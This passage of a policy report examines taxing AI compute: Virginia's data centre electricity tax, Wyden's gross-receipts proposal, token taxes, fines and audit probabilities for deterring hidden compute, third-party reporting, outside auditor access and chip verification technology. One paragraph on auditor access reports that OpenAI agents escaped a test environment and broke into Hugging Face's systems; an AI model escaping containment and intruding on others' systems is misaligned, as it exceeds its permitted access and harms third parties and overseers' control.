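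Collection began slowly. Virginia should have received about $100 million for July and August but collected about $26 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). In mid-October, officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year (Kutner, 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*). The tax raised $66.5 million in October, bringing the total for the first four months of the fiscal year to $91.4 million (Schmidt, 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*). Electricity use cannot have grown that fast, so the poor start probably reflects delays in billing or in identifying taxpayers. Virginia needs almost $64 million a month from November to June to reach its target. Matching October's revenue each month would be enough, but that revenue may include late payments for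 the summer.

The Virginia General Assembly also requires the commission to report data centres' contracted electricity demand every year, which officials will be able to compare with the tax receipts. They could use a large gap between contracted demand and taxed consumption to decide where to investigate, but the gap would not prove evasion, since operators often reserve more power than they use.

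Virginia taxes the running of chips but has kept a sales tax exemption that subsidises their purchase by data centres. The exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, cautions against comparing that figure too directly with the new tax, because the figure includes local taxes, varies with construction and comes from unverified company reports.

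Members of Congress have proposed similar measures. An August bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), would charge data centres above one megawatt 1 cent per kWh and divide the money among five funds, including ones for housing, highways and hazardous waste cleanup. A one-megawatt site can power fewer than 800 H100s, so an owner would need at least 125 separate sites to keep 100,000 of these chips below the threshold. A July bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would require operators to report their electricity and water use.

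### Cloud bills and data centre receipts

A tax on cloud spending would be easy to collect because cloud companies already invoice their customers, and it would cover both training and inference. But the bill for a rented chip is the same at 20 percent utilisation as at 60, and it depends on the customer's bargaining power. With a 5 percent tax, a developer that pays $2 an hour for a chip owes 10 cents an hour, while one that negotiates a price of $1.50 for the same chip owes 7.5 cents. A company would owe no tax for using chips it owns, because it has no cloud bill for them.

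On 6 August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a tax to close that last gap (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). The tax would apply at a low single-digit rate to data centre operators' gross receipts, which are everything a business takes in before it deducts costs (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*). The committee's Democratic staff planned to publish draft legislation in the autumn.

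A company that runs its AI service in its own data centre has no separate receipts for the computing. For the largest firms, the proposal would therefore set a minimum taxable amount made up of part of the cost of the data centre's buildings and equipment, its annual expenses such as wages and electricity, and a markup for profit. The operator would pay tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

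Suppose the counted share of buildings and equipment is $2 billion a year, running costs are $500 million, the markup is 20 percent and the tax rate is 2 percent. The minimum receipts are $3 billion and the tax is $60 million. If the owner runs its chips harder and its electricity bill rises by $20 million, the minimum rises by $24 million and the tax by only $480,000. The proposal taxes internal use, but the amount depends mostly on what the data centre cost to build.

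The minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to any data centre that provides more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. A big customer could avoid the second test by renting just under half of the capacity at each of many smaller data centres, though those centres' actual receipts would still be taxable. Smaller operators would also get relief for older equipment. If a data centre had $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 percent.

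### Chips at purchase or import

A government can collect a purchase tax on chips before they enter a data centre, when sellers and customs officers have records of them. The tax covers every later use, including secret training. It shares the main weakness of an annual charge on chips, and it also encourages owners to keep old chips longer, whereas an annual charge encourages them to retire chips that earn less than the charge. Firms could also stock up before the tax began or rent chips abroad.

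Wyden's plan would indirectly raise the cost of new chips by ending "bonus depreciation" for new data centres. This rule lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of over several years. With a 21 percent corporate tax, deducting $1 billion of chips immediately saves $210 million. Five equal yearly deductions, starting at once, save the same total, but at an 8 percent interest rate those savings are worth about $181 million today. Losing the bonus would therefore cost a profitable buyer about as much as a 3 percent purchase tax. A developer with no taxable profit would lose little at first.

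### Tokens

Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez propose a token tax in *Position*. It would be a percentage of what an AI company charges for tokens. Only companies with revenue above a threshold would pay it. The tax would apply to sales to final consumers, and sales to other businesses would be exempt.

Tokens are a poor measure of operations. A large model may perform a hundred times as many operations per token as a small one. Different models also divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number varies by language. If a company redesigned its tokens so that 800 carried as much text as 1,000 had before, a fixed rate per token would raise a fifth less tax on the same text. Irwin, Wu and Barez are not very worried about this, because they think it would encourage efficiency, but they want separate rates to correct for differences between languages.

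They expect dishonest companies to count tokens in ways that favour themselves, to substitute cheaper models secretly, and to conceal the reasoning tokens that a model generates before its visible answer. A company might even report a high count to customers, who pay by the token, and a low one to the tax authority. Cloud companies would act as intermediaries and check the figures in three stages:

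1. **Black-box checks.** The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own logs, without seeing inside the model. Researchers would still have to develop reliable methods, such as hidden statistical marks in the text that reveal the token count and the model.
2. **Norm rates.** If the count remains doubtful, the company pays for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses per request. Irwin, Wu and Barez take the idea from resource-rich states such as Norway.
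3. **White-box audits.** Outside auditors inspect how the model generated its output. This is the last resort, because companies would have to reveal valuable secrets.

The paper acknowledges that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so a token tax introduced now would need white-box audits. That is a serious weakness because ease of enforcement is supposed to be one of the proposal's two main advantages.

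Norm rates would also leave room for cheating. Suppose the norm is 2,000 tokens per request and the regulator applies it whenever a company reports fewer than 1,500. A company that really averages 2,000 can report 1,500 and hide a quarter of its tokens. Unless there is an additional fine, a company whose model reasons at length and averages 10,000 can report an implausible 1,000 and pay tax on only 2,000. Like the assumed output in Montero's boiler model, the norm also puts no price on using one more token.

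A token tax has a larger gap where nobody sells tokens. A company can download an open model and run it on its own machines, with no cloud company to check the token count. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. But a government that could monitor chips that well would be close to measuring compute directly. The tax would still miss training and a developer's internal use of its own models.

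Irwin, Wu and Barez concede that a tax on operations may be easier to audit. They still prefer taxing tokens, partly because more efficient software would not shrink the tax. But if the tax is a percentage of the price, this is true only if the price stays the same. If competition forces a company to halve its price, the tax also falls by half. A fixed charge per token would avoid this. Irwin, Wu and Barez are also open to combining a token tax with a tax on operations.

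### The objection to taxing an input

Many economists who accept taxes on AI services oppose taxes on compute. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood drew this distinction in a 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution. Albrecht (2026) explains it in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. A government can tax the stock of chips and data centres, or the flow of tokens, images and services that they produce. Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic to taxing the flow, provided that businesses are exempt. This flow is the output people buy. A tax on the operations that chips perform would fall between a stock tax and a flow tax, because it would vary with use but still tax an input.

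Their starting point is that governments depend on taxing work. In their model, quoted in *Position*, the largest share of national income that labour taxes can raise is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε measures how sensitive taxable work is to taxation. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of national income when capital's share is 40 percent, but only 18 percent when its share is 80 percent. Korinek and Lockwood would respond first by taxing consumption. Taxing AI capital would become important later, if AI systems rather than people did most of the consuming.

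The case against taxing inputs comes from a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $100 of compute or $105 of staff time. A 10 percent compute tax raises the first cost to $110, so the insurer uses staff. The work now uses $5 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on insurance policies would have raised money without giving the insurer a reason to switch from compute to staff. Albrecht adds that a tax on an early input passes through every product that depends on it. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

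A tax meant to correct harm should be judged differently. If $100 of compute also did $8 of damage to other people, its real cost would be $108. The staff would then be the better choice, and a tax that led to that choice would prevent waste. Faivre and Cen list correcting such harm first among their reasons for taxing AI. Such harm is also a reason to tax businesses, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt, because a data centre strains the grid just as much when its customers are companies.

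The dispute is partly about how much harm a unit of compute does. Reason Foundation accepts that taxes on cigarettes and carbon are meant to correct for harm, but argues that computing is not a vice because it also helps produce medical advances and translations. Albrecht suggests that the benefits to others might even justify a subsidy, because companies learn from one another's work and cheaper chips help everyone, though he admits that he generally distrusts such arguments because people can use them to claim almost anything. The case for a tax based on harm is strongest for electricity on a strained grid, where a utility can estimate the cost of one more megawatt. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a few training runs may pose most of the danger and a uniform tax would fall mainly on harmless work.

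Albrecht's practical objections are harder to answer. He asks whether taxable compute would include a chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. Firms could relabel their work to avoid a tax with a narrow definition, while a broad definition would cover everything with a processor. Virginia mostly avoided the question by taxing large facilities, but its tax also covers much that has nothing to do with AI.

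He also doubts that a compute tax could pay for large benefits, and quotes Korinek as saying it "would raise a little bit of money". Wyden's staff estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres this year. If a 10 percent tax did not reduce that spending, it would raise about $70 billion, or $200 per American, which could pay for a great deal of AI oversight but not for a basic income.

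Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that experts of different political views often judge AI taxes by their neutrality, meaning whether they avoid favouring one way of producing something over another. Albrecht cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that American taxes already favour machines over workers, because companies pay payroll taxes on their staff but not on their computers. Ending special tax breaks for data centres, as Wyden proposes, would reduce that bias without requiring anyone to define or measure compute, so it is easier to defend on these grounds than his new tax.

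### Moving compute abroad

A tax on chips or electricity applies where the computer is. Albrecht expects an American compute tax to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or other places with cheap power and lower taxes. Training is especially easy to move because no customer is waiting for an immediate reply.

How many firms would move depends on the rate. A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts owes Virginia about $9.6 million a year. It could hold about 77,000 H100s, which would earn more than $1.3 billion a year if rented at $2 an hour each, so the tax alone is unlikely to drive it away. At 35 cents per kWh, the tax would be about $307 million a year, and the owner would have a strong reason to build elsewhere. A rate high enough to restrain compute is therefore also likely to move some of it elsewhere.

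Irwin, Wu and Barez would tax tokens where the customer is. A company that sold a chatbot to people in Greece would owe tax to Greece whether its chips were in Virginia or Abu Dhabi. Moving the data centre would not reduce the tax, and countries with no AI industry of their own would receive some of the revenue.

But a tax at the point of sale protects only revenue from sales. It would not reach a training run in another country until the model had paying customers, and it would never reach a model its developer kept for internal use. A business might also avoid the tax by buying AI services through a foreign subsidiary. The token tax does not relieve a local grid, because it gives companies no reason to move their data centres or use less power. An electricity tax can relieve the grid by driving a data centre away, but the same demand then appears somewhere else.

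Wyden's staff leave open how to treat foreign data centres, but they specify a rule for data centres in space. If an owner claimed that its satellite was outside American tax jurisdiction, American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments to the owner. Withholding could also work for computing that Americans rent in Canada or the Gulf. A company that uses its own foreign data centre makes no such payment, so withholding would not work unless the law also assigned a value to that internal use.

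Smaller countries may struggle to keep any such tax. When European governments taxed digital services, which American companies dominate, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that a group of countries, perhaps led by the European Union, could resist that pressure better than one acting alone. A common rate would also give companies less reason to move computing between member countries.

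## How much auditing makes honest reporting the cheaper choice?

Each stand-in for compute use misses some of it, so a government that wants to charge for actual use has to ask firms what they used and punish false answers. How well that works depends on the size of the fine and the chance that the regulator discovers and proves the offence. A larger fine can make up for rarer detection, but only up to the legal maximum.

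### The fine and the gain

Suppose a firm gains G by hiding some of its compute and faces a fine F with detection probability p. Hiding then costs the firm p × F on average. A firm that is indifferent to risk will report honestly when

p × F > G, which is the same as F > G / p

Suppose the tax is $0.70 per 10^18 operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, performs 10^18 operations in about 42 minutes. The tax is therefore about $1 an hour, half the chip's rental price of $2 an hour. This is a heavy tax, but a large firm still saves fairly little by hiding a moderate amount of compute. A firm with 100,000 such chips that hides 3 × 10^25 operations, about nine days' work, saves 30 million × $0.70, or $21 million. If the regulator has a one in ten chance of proving this, the fine must exceed $210 million to make honest reporting cheaper.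 If the chance is one in two, a fine of just over $42 million is enough.

These figures assume that the firm pays only the fine. If the regulator also collects the $21 million of unpaid tax, the fine only has to exceed $189 million at p = 0.1 and $21 million at p = 0.5.

Now suppose the firm uses the same hidden operations to finish a model before its rivals, and the lead is worth $5 billion. At p = 0.1, the fine must exceed $50 billion.

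| What the firm gains by hiding | Fine needed at p = 0.1 | Fine needed at p = 0.5 | Fine needed if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21 million of tax | $210 million | $42 million | $21 million |
| A lead worth $5 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Under a plain tax, a firm would rarely have to hide a training run to get the lead. It could declare the operations, pay $21 million and keep the $5 billion. Hiding the run could gain it the $5 billion when the rules forbid the run, when it cannot buy enough permits, or when a declaration would alert its rivals. Audits that keep firms honest about a tax could therefore fail once the government adds a strict limit, if staff and fines stay the same.

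### How large can fines be?

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that set fines for developers of advanced AI. The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine providers for breaking the Act's rules on these models or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. The Act does not tax or ration compute, but a developer that sent the Commission a false figure for training compute could be fined.

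These powers are recent. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

For a firm with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. That is 71 times the $21 million of tax, so a 1.4 percent chance of detection would deter the evasion if the firm expected the full fine. It probably would not expect that, because the Commission has to consider how serious the offence was and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce it. Poland's fine of ten times the unpaid pollution tax is a more realistic guide. At that rate, the fine would be $210 million, and the regulator would have to catch the firm more than one time in ten to deter evasion.

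The maximum European fine cannot deter a firm from misreporting to gain a $5 billion lead, whatever the probability of detection. Even a firm certain to be caught would pay $1.5 billion and come out $3.5 billion ahead. More auditors cannot solve this unless the government can also take away the lead. If it could cancel the whole $5 billion whenever it caught the firm, honest reporting would be more profitable once the detection probability p exceeded 5 / 6.5, or about 77 percent. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but this would remove only the European part of the lead.

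A maximum fine based on turnover deters young firms least. If the firm's revenue had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion within a year, its maximum fine would be $300 million, because the fine is based on the previous year's revenue. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no sales would face at most €15 million. At p = 0.1, that would deter only offences worth less than €1.5 million to the laboratory. Raising the legal maximum would have a limited effect, since no government can collect $50 billion from a firm that doesn't have it. Criminal penalties for executives would not depend on what the firm can pay, but prosecutors would have to prove who knew what.

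### Losing a licence

A government can threaten a firm's future business as well as fine it. Suppose a firm earns $4 billion a year in profit from chips it needs a licence to run, and would lose the licence for two years if the regulator proved it had hidden compute. Detection would cost the firm $9.5 billion, including the $1.5 billion fine. If p exceeds about 53 percent, honest reporting is the better choice even when hiding compute would gain the firm the $5 billion lead.

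Regulators do shut down businesses. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that about a tenth of the industrial plants studied in Gujarat had their utilities disconnected at least once in a single year. But those were small and medium-sized factories, mostly in textiles. Hospitals, banks and the government itself may depend on a large AI company, so a threat to shut it down completely is hard to believe. A threat to withdraw the right to run some of its chips would be more credible. The threat is also weakest when the regulator needs it most, because a firm that expects its next model to transform the economy may not care about two years of lost profit.

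Firms also have to believe that an audit is coming. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that loses all its future business if an inspector catches it breaking the rules. The firm doesn't know whether the inspector can carry out many audits or only a few, and each period without an audit lowers its estimate of the inspector's capacity. After enough of these periods, under the model's conditions, any firm that is not committed to obeying the rules will break them, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can.

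Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm thinks the regulator is equally likely to manage an audit of it in 40 percent of years or in only 5 percent. It initially puts the chance of an audit in a given year at 22.5 percent. Its estimate falls to 12 percent after three years without an audit and to 8 percent after five. If the two possibilities were 30 and 15 percent instead, the estimate would also start at 22.5 percent but would still be 19 percent after five years without an audit. A dependable minimum number of audits can therefore deter better than occasional bursts. Lukyanov proves that a long enough period without audits leads to violations, but that period can be very long when the firm is patient, and a single audit that finds nothing may restore the inspector's reputation.

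### Deposits, confessions and repeat offenders

With a deposit like those in the Surat pollution market, the regulator doesn't have to chase a firm that has gone bankrupt or moved its assets abroad. A government could also set the deposit by the number of chips instead of by revenue, so that a laboratory with no sales would have as much to lose as an established company with the same number of chips. At $10,000 a chip, the owner of 100,000 chips would put down $1 billion. Deposits that firms could bear can secure a tax but not a prohibition, because even at p = 0.5, deterring a $5 billion gain would take a $10 billion deposit, or $100,000 a chip, which is more than an H100 costs.

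The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained in 1994 why lighter treatment for firms that report their own breaches saves auditors work. Suppose the fine is $500 million and p is 0.1, so a firm that has hidden its compute expects to lose $50 million. It will confess if the government lets it pay $45 million instead. The offer does not encourage hiding, because $45 million is more than the $21 million of tax the firm saved. The offer has to end when an audit begins, or firms would wait for the auditors before confessing.

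Allowing confessions doesn't make a limited fine a stronger deterrent. The firm with a $5 billion lead would confess only if that cost it less than the $50 million it expected to lose by staying silent, and such a small charge would not have deterred it. Confessions still help a safety regulator, which may learn of a dangerous run in time to act. They also let a firm correct an honest mistake, such as a cluster missing from its records, without being treated as a cheat. Employees are another source of information. The EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected breaches, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

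A regulator with a fixed number of auditors can get more honest reporting by auditing past offenders more often. The economist Winston Harrington used this idea in 1988 to explain why firms obey rules even when the fines are small. Suppose 30 data centre owners could each save $21 million a year by hiding compute, the maximum fine is $80 million, and the regulator has enough staff for seven audits a year. If it chooses owners at random, p is 0.23, the expected fine is under $19 million, and all 30 owners hide compute. If the regulator instead keeps every offender on a watch list for five years, it can audit half of that list each year and a tenth of the other owners. An owner on the list expects a fine of $40 million for hiding compute, so it reports honestly. The list settles at ten owners, because two of the other 20 are caught each year and each stays on it for five years. With the same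 seven audits a year, a third of the owners are now honest at any time, instead of none.

A watch list helps a tax collector, but it comes too late for a safety regulator, because it starts only after an offence and one hidden training run might be enough to cause the harm.

### Income that someone else reports

Most of these remedies need a fairly high probability of detection, which a regulator can raise without more audits if someone other than the taxpayer supplies the figures. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups warning of a possible audit.

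Danish employers, banks and other institutions report much of what people earn directly to the tax authority. The auditors found that people evaded tax on about 0.3 percent of this income, compared with roughly 40 percent of the income they reported themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. The same tax rates and fines applied to both. Overall evasion was low because institutions reported most income, and the study concluded that most Danes pay because they cannot cheat rather than because they don't want to.

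In the working paper that preceded the article, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) also report that people audited in the experiment declared substantially more self-reported income the next year, presumably because they now thought detection more likely. The warning letters also raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit. Neither audits nor letters had an effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion left to prevent.

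A cloud company could report its customers' compute use to the tax office, as an employer reports wages. Suppose a developer rents chips that run at 40 percent of peak. To hide 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have to leave about 21 million chip-hours out of its own report. At $2 an hour, those hours would cost $42 million, and the bill would also appear in the cloud company's accounts, so a computer at the tax office could find the mismatch automatically. A developer that rents from several companies would need one taxpayer number for all of them, so that the office could add up the reports.

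But chip-hours don't show utilisation, so the developer would still declare that itself. If it rented 100,000 chips for 100 days, it could hide the same 3 × 10^25 operations by reporting 36.5 percent utilisation instead of 40. The cloud company would have to report readings from its machines as well as its bills. Otherwise the figure that is easiest to falsify would still be self-reported, the category in which Danes hid about 40 percent.

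Cloud companies are also less neutral than a typical employer or bank. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A cloud company that accurately reports a large customer's use may also lose that customer to a competitor that doesn't. A government would have to fine cloud companies for false reports too, and check some of their figures itself.

When a company computes in its own data centre, no outside party reports its utilisation. If developers that rent their chips are almost certain to be caught misreporting and those that own them are not, the tax gives developers a reason to build their own data centres. A government could reduce this incentive by taxing owners at a high assumed utilisation unless they proved a lower one, but the proof would have to come from an auditor, whom somebody would have to choose and pay.

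### Who hires the auditor?

Starting in 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential had to hire a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements properly. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

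They tested an alternative on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees ($900).
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
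- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The best half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of its plants. Auditors under that system had reported only 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particulates, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent. Many auditors seem to have made up a number that would pass without attracting attention.

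The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants, from 29 percent of readings to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Pollution at these plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut back most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

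Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the rechecks.

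A compute regulator could adopt most of this cheaply. It could collect a small levy from every large owner of chips, use the money to pay auditors, and assign the auditors at random. It could also look for the same kind of clustering, and recheck firms when several of them declare utilisation near the bottom of the plausible range or training runs just under a legal threshold.

The recheck is harder to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and expect similar smoke, but last month's computing operations can't be measured again, so a second auditor could only examine whatever records the machines had left. Few people are qualified to audit an AI company, which is also a problem. Assigning auditors at random does little good if there are only three to choose from and all of them hope to work for the company later.

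### What can auditors see in late 2026?

Outside experts now have more access to AI companies than before. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

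OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Neither company set up its arrangement to count compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the job of embedded evaluators is to verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models and training methods are safe. Anthropic says it offers evaluators deep access partly because some information, such as compute, is too commercially sensitive to publish. The METR team might therefore see compute figures, but it has no duty to add them up or report them to a tax office.

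It could still affect the chance of detection. Six people who talk to staff every day and use the company's tools would have a fair chance of hearing about a large secret training run, because many employees would know of it. They would be much less likely to notice that the company had declared 36.5 percent utilisation instead of 40. So the arrangement may be more useful against the hidden race, where fines are weakest, than against ordinary tax evasion.

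SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. The last point matters most for a tax or permit scheme. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those examiners.

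Access can be far narrower after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

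Goyal and colleagues also used simulated audits to test what helps auditors most. More data and computing power helped more than access to the model's inner workings in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But access was decisive in detecting a developer that had replaced the model's real answer with a false one. These audits concerned the behaviour of models, not their use of chips, but a false compute declaration resembles a substituted answer more than it resembles a difference in treatment between groups. An auditor who sees only the figures a firm chooses to supply may not be able to make up for the lack of access by asking for more figures.

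In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors much of what they need for this purpose, including records of how a company allocates its compute. They define four levels of audit assurance, regarding the first as the best current practice and recommending the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They also want companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

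Governments have legal powers that these private auditors lack, but few people to use them. The European Commission can now demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). These staff assess what models can do, so a government that introduced a compute tax would have to hire and train its own inspectors and pass a law giving them access to data centres.

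## What can verification technology show about how chips are used?

Inspectors who enter a data centre can count its chips, but they can't observe what the chips are computing. Christoph is confident that this limit can be overcome. He writes that compute is "metered, logged and billed" and that outsiders can verify it independently, much as they can measure carbon emissions at a smokestack.

A verifier, meaning anyone who checks a firm's compute use on a government's behalf, can measure the electricity entering a data centre and the data leaving it, because each passes through a few cables. But the only counters for operations are inside the chips, and the chips' owner controls them. The verifier therefore has to infer the number of operations from several kinds of evidence.

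Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms by how close each was in April to being usable. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working system or functional prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no new science, those that "require R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to one. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and researchers have since published several relevant tests.

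### Where are the chips?

A chip registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. The manufacturer would give every chip an identifier, and owners would report each sale, move or disposal. This is feasible because so few factories make such chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Ansari rates registries as near-term. They would show how many chips each company owns, which many companies prefer to keep secret, but not how the chips are used.

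Someone also has to check that the chips are at the locations listed in the registry. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer, and using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. A software version could be ready soon, but a tamper-resistant hardware version still needs research and development.

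The United States may soon require such checks for exported chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill. Rehman objects that the act would accept "periodic" on-site audits instead of location signals, without requiring the audits to be unannounced.

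The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

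Registries and location checks cannot find chips that were never registered. Governments can look for these chips using satellite images, electricity records and infrared cameras that detect waste heat, but small sites are easy to miss. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than 1/800 of what the 100,000-chip fleet would draw.

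### How hard do the chips run?

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's records can show most of how they are used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits", in which cloud companies would use these records to calculate each customer's total operations. The regulator would see the total but none of the customer's code or data. Ansari rates cloud records as deployable now.

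A verifier can use power meters to check how busy chips are when developers own their data centres. With the power figures used earlier for busy and idle chips, 100,000 chips that were busy half the time would average 85 megawatts. If the owner claimed they were busy only a quarter of the time, it would have to explain why the meter showed 85 megawatts instead of the expected 62.5.

But a chip can be busy while performing few operations, and its power use isn't proportional to the number it performs. An owner whose chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed could declare 30 percent and blame inefficient software, and the meter might not disprove it. To check the claim, a verifier would need to know how fast a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the open research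 problems.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether delays in calculations and memory access can indicate that a chip is in use, even when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that houses it. These delays show patterns of activity but do not give a count of operations that a government could tax.

Only a trustworthy counter inside the chip would measure compute the way a pump measures petrol. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, not for resisting tampering, and the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari considers them adequate for domestic rules when cloud companies cooperate, but the weakest option when the owner is dishonest.

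Two stronger designs have been proposed but not built. One would spread about 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would hold an allowance that shrank with every authorised computation, and part of the chip would stop working when the allowance ran out. The other, FlexHEG, would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitored everything going in and out.

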